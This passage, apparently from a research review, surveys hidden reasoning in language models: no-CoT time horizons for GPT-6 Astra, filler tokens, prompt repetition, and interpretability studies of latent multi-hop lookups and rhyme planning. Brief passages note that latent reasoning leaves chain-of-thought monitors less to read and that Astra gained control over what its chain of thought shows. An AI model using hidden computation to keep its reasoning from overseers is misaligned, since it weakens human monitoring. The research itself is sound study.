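Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as one would expect if it carries out the steps. A memorised answer would more likely still be correct after the rewording. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance, but adding the last step lowers accuracy by 42 points, even though Einstein's birthplace is probably the best-known fact in the chain. The number of steps seems to matter more here than how obscure each fact is.

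Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven plausible elements. Lucky guesses could therefore account for some of Sol's 30% from Belgrade, but not for Astra's 100%.

Other prompts show the same gap. Asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake, Astra was right every time and Sol never was. When the prompt instead described the grain through Japan's flag and national drink, Astra was still right every time and Sol was right 5% of the time. Both models failed completely on a short coded message that came with one worked example. Subramani's rough summary is that when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact, Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three.

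The test uses twenty-four handmade prompts, which is a small sample. Running each prompt many times measures how consistently a model answers that question, but not how well it would answer other questions of the same length. Subramani presents the test as a way to build intuition.

### Time horizons

A no-CoT time horizon expresses the same ability in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. To estimate it, researchers collect tasks with known human times, test the model on them, and fit a curve. A standard form is

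P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how fast success declines with length. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the horizon.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) bases its estimate on 31 short-answer tests from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. *Think Fast* estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, with a margin of error from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Its median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

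These tests were too easy for Astra. In the full suite, which adds six tests with longer answers, it scored at least 98% on ten tests, and the suite had few long tasks on which it could fail. The fitted curve was nearly flat (b = 0.276), with a horizon of 2.5 hours and no upper limit on the horizon's margin of error. Taken literally, the curve predicts that Astra would solve, without written steps, 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

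The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical harder tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This steepened the curve and lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, with a margin of error from 8 minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

A commenter objected that the invented zeros contradict what the fitted curve predicts from the real data. The researchers answered that the curve is not very informative when the model gets almost everything right, and that Astra already fails many puzzles that people solve quickly. Their assumption is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on it. With a single invented test of 32-hour tasks, the horizon is 1.6 hours, and with twenty tests that start at one hour, it is 13 minutes. Leaving out the saturated tests instead gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably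 too low because it ignores everything Astra has mastered.

The scores on individual tests need no such assumptions. The table gives the percentage correct on the suite's reasoning tests, with no written steps.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Lookups in a chain | 63 | 100 |
| Sally–Anne (who believes what) | 59 | 99 |
| GSM1k (school word problems) | 84 | 97 |
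| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 28 | 92 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Tower of London (planning moves) | 37 | 70 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Puzzle Baron (logic puzzles) | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3 | 15 |

GSM1k imitates GSM8K, where Kurtulush's 2024 models failed on most problems without written steps. Astra now solves nearly all such problems without them. It also made no mistakes on chained lookups of up to ten hops. The ARC-AGI scores are not comparable with the usual ones, because the suite's short-answer tasks require a single token instead of the whole grid required by the original puzzles. The comparison between the two models is also slightly uneven, because Astra had a different system prompt that told it to answer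 from immediate recall and helped suppress its reasoning.

Sudoku and KenKen are the clearest failures. Both require a solver to track many constraints and often to try a number and take it back, which is difficult in one pass. When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each test, Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 90 seconds for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. So a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes does not mean that Astra can do in its activations everything a person can do in that time. Subramani's questions are further evidence of this, because people who knew the facts could answer the ones Astra missed in under two minutes, except for the pure puzzles.

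The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made its own estimate using mathematics competition problems. The estimate, which OpenAI published in Astra's system card, was 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra could also do far more without a chain of thought than its predecessors. It improved even on tasks that require an immediate number, where it cannot reason in the reply or through calls to other software. This concerns OpenAI because a monitor has less to read when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI had no plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, but the time-horizon researchers got the same effect with the low-effort setting and their instruction.

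### Memorised material, greater ability or looping

Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems, because one release had apparently brought three years of progress. No-CoT horizons had been doubling about once a year, and the institute's two figures differ by slightly more than three doublings.

The invented questions changed Subramani's mind, and randomly generated ones are stronger evidence because nobody can have memorised the answers. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, wrote a program that produces long lists of small calculations. One list starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3. The first line, b = b − d, makes b 6. Then d = a + 1 makes d 9, b = b − c makes b 4, and c = d − b makes c 5. After 20 such lines, the model must immediately give the final value of d. The list length at which Astra was right half the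 time was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's.

Baert noticed that Astra could predict some results from statistical regularities without doing all the steps. For example, a division often leaves a small number whatever came before it. New versions of the test used only operations that can produce any value, such as swaps, addition and subtraction. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still outperformed the others by a factor of about three. A model can also merge a list of swaps in pairs, as with the five cups, so even these versions do not strictly measure serial depth. Baert tried to include Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's system blocked the requests as a possible attempt to copy the model.

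Memorised answers may have raised Astra's mathematics horizon, but they cannot account for the whole improvement. Training data could also help less directly. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models got 97% of the single facts right but only about 1% of the two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. When the researchers added training text that combined facts in this way for some of the people, two-hop accuracy for those people rose to as much as 76%. It stayed at 1 or 2% for everyone else in every version of the experiment.

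If large models work the same way, Astra might do better because its training text links more facts together. But Karmim and colleagues tested only models with up to 774 million parameters, and Llama's success with the fictional Scala enthusiast shows that a larger model can sometimes combine facts about a person it has never seen in such linked text. Scala itself, though, the middle item in that chain, presumably appeared in many texts that connect it to other things. Linked training text would also not explain Astra's results on random arithmetic.

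Another explanation is that Astra is simply a more capable model. Subramani attributes this view to OpenAI and finds it unsatisfying, because a more capable model would still need some mechanism for fitting more lookups into one pass. The objection is fair, but ordinary improvements in training could provide that mechanism, since a model that retrieves each fact sooner and more reliably has more layers left for the next one. Gemini 3 Pro did several times better than GPT-4 on two-hop questions.

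The third candidate is Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes reports that Astra loops through some of its layers, and a reply from OpenAI researchers that they had limited the looping. Subramani now leans towards this explanation. A second run through the same layers would give the model another chance to find a fact stored in an early layer, much like the repairs in *Hopping Too Late*. Looping would also explain how Astra could be so much better than GPT-4 even though OpenAI says their serial depths are similar.

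Some evidence points the other way. Balesni and colleagues saw no improvement when they put invented facts into layers in the right order, so access to the right layer was not enough, at least for newly taught facts. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, argues that repeated layers add hidden computation much as extra layers in a larger model would, which makes looping hard to tell apart from greater size. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over what it writes in its chain of thought. That control rose together with the no-CoT scores, but OpenAI's statement does not cover the scores.

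Looping is plausibly part of the explanation, but none of these tests can show how large a part. Measuring that would require comparing two models of the same size and with the same training, one with loops and one without.

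## Giving a model extra tokens that say nothing

Written reasoning gives a model both intermediate results and extra forward passes. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, have no relevant content, so they provide only the extra passes. Testers place them between the question and the answer. If written reasoning helps only because it adds computation, the same number of dots should help just as much, but if it helps only because of its content, dots should not help at all.

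### How an empty token could help

A prompt might consist of the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", ten dots and the word "Answer:". The model runs all its layers at every dot, where attention can bring in information from the question. The activations at one dot could represent 74 and those at another 6. The model could then retrieve both numbers at the answer position and add them. Without the dots, it has to do the same work at the positions of the question and the answer.

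Filler tokens such as dots must come after the question for the model to use them to work on it. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so dots placed before the question have the same activations whatever the question is.

Dots also add no layers. If the model computes 74 at layer 30 while processing a dot, later positions can use it only from layer 31 upwards, whereas they could use a written "74" from the lowest layer. Because the number of layers stays fixed, a transformer remains within TC0 as long as the number of dots grows at most polynomially with the question's length.

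### Early tests found no benefit

In 2022, Wei's group ran an early control that used as many dots as there were characters in the equation for each problem, and the model did no better than when it answered directly. Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with periods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and also saw no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that, in the 2023 tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with filler as with immediate answers on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

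These results could mean that transformers can't use filler, or that these models had never learned to, perhaps because the benchmarks contained few problems that filler could help with. Pfau and colleagues designed a task to find out which.

### Three items that sum to zero

In the 3SUM task, the model sees a list of items, each a short row of digits. It has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit place, where sums wrap around at 10. For items x₁ to xₙ, the question is whether three different positions satisfy

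xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10).

With the items 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes. The first digits of the last three add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both count as zero.

One written solution lists the sum of every pair, here 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90, and checks whether a third item brings any of them to zero. For instance, 10 and 73 make 83, and adding 27 gives zero. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the model could compute them all at the same time. With filler, it could use each dot to add one pair in one layer and look for the missing item in the next. At the answer position, it would then check whether it had found one at any dot. Twelve items make 66 pairs but 220 triples, so handling pairs at separate positions saves a lot of work.

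Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch on 10 million examples. Half of the examples had the pair sums written out, and the other half had dots instead. They trained separate models to answer immediately, with five times as many passes through the data. Both kinds of model learned the task with six items. With twelve, the models using dots got 100% right and those answering immediately got 66%, which the researchers describe as near random.

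To check that the model was using the dots to compute its answer, the researchers froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the model had 60% of them. An efficient method would need about half, because there were roughly twice as many dots as pairs. On an easier version of the task, which such a model can solve without extra tokens, 2% of the dots were enough.

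The models learned to use the dots only when trained on the right examples. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen items stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than immediate answers. Such examples do not show the model what to compute at each dot. They also mixed dots with a different kind of written solution, which checked the first digits of a triple and went on to the second digits only if the first summed to zero. In eight of nine runs, what the model learned from these solutions did not carry over to dots. The ninth model scored above 95% but hardly needed the dots.

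Solutions that people write are usually more like the second kind, with each step depending on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although the architecture didn't prevent it.

In another task, the model had to unscramble the input and count pairs that sum to zero. The input revealed how to undo the scramble only at the end. The filler here repeated the scrambled input. The best of five runs scored 78.7% with immediate answers, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

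Goyal and colleagues took a more general approach in *Think Before You Speak* (2023). They added a "pause" token to the vocabulary and inserted several copies of it before the model answered. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models trained with pause tokens throughout their initial training improved on a range of benchmarks, but adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

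### Filler in models that nobody trained to use it

More recent models can benefit from filler without special training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, line breaks, tabs, periods, dashes or padding tokens into multiple-choice prompts for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model, SmolLM2, had the largest gain, 12.4 percentage points. With 64 spaces, its score on school science questions rose from 42.7% to 53.0%. Qwen2.5-32B's best score with spaces was 95.4%, compared with 95.2% without them. Most models' accuracy fell sharply when the filler grew much longer than 1,024 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B fell to 25.7%, about what guessing would give.

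Jang and colleagues conclude that the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity. They may be right, but a small model's score can also change with the layout of the prompt, and they did not test filler placed before the question. The "up to 12.4 points" figure is also the best result from many combinations of filler token and length.

Larger models show a different pattern. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required them to answer immediately. The table shows the percentage they answered correctly when given the problem alone, the problem followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, or five copies of the problem.

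| Model | Question alone | Counting to 300 | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

The weakest models gained nothing, the reverse of what Jang's group found. On randomly generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro gained about 7 points on the competition problems but dropped from 53.2% to 31.8% on the arithmetic.

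A reader suggested that the prompt might have encouraged the model by describing the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. When the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens" instead, the score stayed at 51.1%. When the prompt announced filler but didn't include any, the score was 45.8%, almost the same as with no filler. The gain therefore came from the tokens themselves. Their content mattered little, since dots and lorem ipsum dummy text worked about as well as counting. Greenblatt cautions that the gains might all come from better arithmetic, even on problems where arithmetic isn't the hard part for people.

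Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, moved the filler. They gave Opus 4.5 the word "pause" many times over, either after the question or before it:

| Task | No filler | Filler after the question | Filler before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 45.8% | 52.5% | 44.2% |

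Filler before the question made no clear difference, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

The researchers also compared 13 models using counting as filler. The most dramatic result, an apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, is the least reliable. When prompted to count before answering, the model wrote out reasoning in roughly 90% of its replies. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining problems may have been easier. Some kinds of filler also disrupted the answer format. Lists of animals or fruit cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to zero because the model wrote at great length instead of giving short answers.

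### GPT-6 Astra

Astra already solves most competition problems without written steps, and it solves more with filler. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests counting tokens as filler on some of the suite's benchmarks. The table gives the score without filler and the change in percentage points, corrected for guessing, with 10, 100 and 500 filler tokens.

| Test | No filler | 10 | 100 | 500 |
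|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Sally–Anne | 99.0% | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Scheming (Numeric) | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

With 500 filler tokens, Astra missed about half as many competition problems as it did without them. With 1,000, the gain was slightly smaller, at 11.6 points. Gains on other tests were small or absent. However, Astra already had perfect or nearly perfect scores on several of them, such as causal reasoning and chained lookups, so these results cannot show whether filler would help on harder versions.

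Scores on Scheming (Numeric), one of the suite's strategy tests, got worse. The test has only 106 questions, so the drop with 500 filler tokens could be chance, but the drops with 10 and 100 are too large to be chance. The shortest filler lowered scores the most, which is odd because if filler distracted the model, more of it should have lowered scores further.

### Repeating the prompt

Repeating the question adds as many positions as an equally long row of dots, but those positions contain useful text. The model processes the early words of the first copy before it has seen the later ones, but it can use the whole question when it processes each word of the second copy.

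Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt to seven models that they had told not to reason. This significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. On a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score from 21.3% to 97.3%. The names come before the question in that prompt, so a model that sees the prompt only once reads them without knowing which one it will need. Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question.

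As a control, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated prompt, and accuracy did not improve. The gains in their tests therefore came from the repeated text, not the extra positions. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model gets a second copy anyway.

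An earlier paper, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. When a task includes a passage to read, repeating only the question leaves the passage in the prompt just once.

Repetition also helped more reliably than filler in Greenblatt's tests. Ten copies of the problem raised GPT-5.2's score on the generated arithmetic from 25.0% to 33.3%, while filler made no significant difference. For the strongest Claude models, repetition and filler worked about equally well, which suggests that these models could use almost any extra positions.

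### What happens at the dots

Higher accuracy does not reveal what a model computes at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions with known intermediate values. The table shows the percentage correct without and then with filler. (Kimi got easier equations.)

| Type of question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number | 54 → 72 | not reported |
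| The sum of two atomic numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| One letter of a name the model must recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| A small system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Filler before the question again gave no gain. When the filler came after the question, the answer position in the middle layers of DeepSeek V3 attended much less to the question and more to the dots, which in turn attended to the question.

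Brauer and colleagues then translated the activations at the dots into vocabulary scores. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers were often still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

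The model might not use a number that can be read from its activations. To test this, the researchers ran pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question into the other. The answer to the question that supplied the activations rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the two-fact task, copying only the 12 positions where the first atomic number was most readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53. The model evidently uses what it stores at the dots, but the fact that its answer switched completely in only a modest share of cases suggests that the question also influences the answer in other ways.

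Some gains from filler have a different cause. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples, and counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, the model still scored 60.7%. Those positions could not have computed anything about the question, so the filler may have helped by shifting the position of the answer or by changing how the model spread its attention. A small improvement from filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless a test like Brauer's supports it.

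### What filler can replace

Filler provides more of the benefit of written reasoning on some problems than on others. In Pfau's pair-counting task, filler recovered 91% of the gap between immediate answers and written steps. On Greenblatt's competition problems, counting to 300 recovered only about an eighth of the gap between Opus 4.5's immediate answers and the 90.6% it scored with 12,000 tokens available for reasoning. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pfau's models, unlike Opus, had trained with filler. But the problems also differ in structure. Counting pairs breaks down into many small jobs that a model can do in parallel, while a competition problem usually has steps that depend on earlier results.

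Baherwani and colleagues' comparison of seven open-weight models supports the same conclusion. Counting did not clearly improve any model's score on multi-step arithmetic, but it raised four models' scores on multiplication by 3 to 7 points. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 independent single-digit products, whereas nested arithmetic has to proceed from the innermost brackets outwards.

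Filler can help even when steps depend on one another, provided the whole chain fits into the model's layers. Solving one of Brauer's systems of equations means starting from 50 and computing 100, 79, 158 and 129, each from the value before it. Filler helped most on this type of question. The values appeared across the layers in the same order as when DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, but were spread over the filler dots. The extra positions seem to have made the model more reliable on short chains without enabling it to complete longer ones.

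Adding more dots cannot help when a chain needs more steps than the layers can carry out and has no parallel shortcut. The model then has to write down an intermediate result.

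## Evidence of intermediate steps and planning inside the model

Researchers may be able to read a number from a model's activations even if the model never uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the model's output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan to keep counting. The probe would only show a correlation between the activations and the later text.

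To test whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change its activations and let it continue. They can suppress part of an activation, add a vector that represents something else (activation steering), or copy in activations from another prompt (patching). A large enough change to the activations will alter almost any output, so the output has to change in the specific way the hypothesis predicts.

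### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Individual neurons in such models tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward blocks with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many stand for something a person can name, such as Texas.

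A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how to build a "replacement model" from these features and trace which features activate which others on a given prompt. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested their hypotheses by changing the features in Haiku itself.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

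In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

So Haiku uses an unwritten "Texas" to reach its answer. But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which look like a memorised association between the two names. Haiku seems to use the two-step route and the direct one together.

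### When the first fact comes too late

Biran and colleagues corrected many wrong answers to such questions by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which suggested that the first fact had appeared too late.

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to read names from activations. They inserted an activation vector into an unrelated prompt that gets the model to describe things, then checked what it described. To exclude shortcuts, they also removed questions that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

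In the remaining questions, the middle layers passed information from the word "Imagine" to the last position. The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate name first appeared and how many failures the researchers could repair by patching at either position.

| Model | Layer when the answer was right | Layer when it was wrong | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at the last position |
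|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repairs show that many failing models could have found the answer if they had been able to rerun some layers. They are weaker evidence that the models failed because they retrieved the first fact too late. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared three layers later when the model failed than when it succeeded, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier. One of those two, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest repair rate. Extra layers may help with the second lookup even when the first was on time. Biran and colleagues say that this route is probably one of several and that their methods of reading activations are approximate.

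Longer chains fit a strict order of steps less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. In Llama, the intermediate name in two-hop questions first appeared around layer 5 on average, and the answer around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last position around layer 4, and the first intermediate name appeared at the position of the question's subject only around layer 6.

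Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. In their interventions, this early recall influenced the answer, more strongly in the weaker model and on longer chains. An answer that appears this early may come from a direct association, like the one between Dallas and Austin. A correct four-hop answer therefore does not prove that the model took four steps in order.

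### Adding 36 and 59 along two paths

Haiku also combines two paths when it adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a result ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

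When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but its activations showed no such procedure. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through a separate process.

The last-digit feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. In one list of citations, Haiku had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

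In a two-step calculation, the model also has to avoid writing the intermediate result as the answer. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. According to the attribution graph, features for 4 + 5 make "9" a more likely output, while features that respond to the rest of the expression feed the 9 into the multiplication. The model would need the same kind of unwritten intermediate result for (14 + 9 − 5) × 2, although the researchers treat this graph as suggestive.

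### A rhyme chosen before the line

The examples so far concern the next token, but in a poem a model may also prepare a word that it will write several tokens later. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the second line began, which suggests that Haiku did not wait until the end of the line to find a rhyme.

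When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers also suppressed the features for both planned words and added one for "green", testing one position at a time. This changed the final word only at the newline.

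They then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because one of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

The 70% figure measures how often the intervention worked, not how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either Haiku did not plan or their tools failed to detect the plan.

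The researchers also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper presents selected successes, which they call "existence proofs", and they say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, they cannot explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

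### The same test in other models

Smaller models can rhyme without planning ahead. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word. No feature met this standard. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

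Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a plan at the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the newline made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. But the line kept its original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out".

The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Haiku result, which concerns a much larger model.

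Jacopin also found that even randomly chosen features had their largest effect just before the model wrote the next token. In tests that compare positions, the position where an intervention works best is therefore not necessarily where the model makes its choice. This tendency cannot explain the Haiku result, where the effective position came several words before the rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline, on average eight tokens before the model wrote that word. In the largest models of three families, these probes did much better than probes at the first token of the new line. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

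Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching at the newline had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Both continued to rely on the last word of the first line, where patching did change the rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. Patching there in its most effective layer produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across them.

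Ma and Rui traced most of this effect in Gemma to five attention heads (small parts of the attention blocks). Around layer 30, these heads copied the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui measured whether the line ended in a given rhyme, so Gemma may have carried forward only a sound, whereas Haiku had features for particular words.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding the average difference between the activations for two rhymes to the models' activations. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that such planning is universal in language models.

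However, the last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in all the models. At the newline, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the last word is much like changing that word in the prompt, so a model that doesn't plan and uses the word only when generating the rhyme would react in the same way. The stronger evidence for planning in these models comes from the words before the rhyme.

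### Whether the earlier words prepare for the later one

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word or idea later, and that representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning.

The shortest such plans cover only the word after next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". Of five Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model consistently wrote "an" where it was needed. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, making such features five times as strong corrected many errors.

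The researchers found similar features in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" because the answer is 1. This suggests that the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as a fixed phrase, like one long word. Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Couplets gave little sign of backward planning. Steering at the end of the first line made the 14-billion-parameter model switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time; without steering, it rhymed about 60% of the time. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. But while the researchers kept steering, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones, so the new words did not lead to it any better.

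The attribution graphs suggest that this is because features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. In a small minority of couplets, larger models did have features for a specific word shortly before they wrote it, such as "night" before "in the night".

Maar and colleagues tested the words in between differently. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete the remaining text. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words led up to it. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried much of the rhyme information, and they mattered mostly towards the end of the line. The two studies reach different conclusions about how much planning there is, but in both, the rhyme mainly affects the few words just before it.

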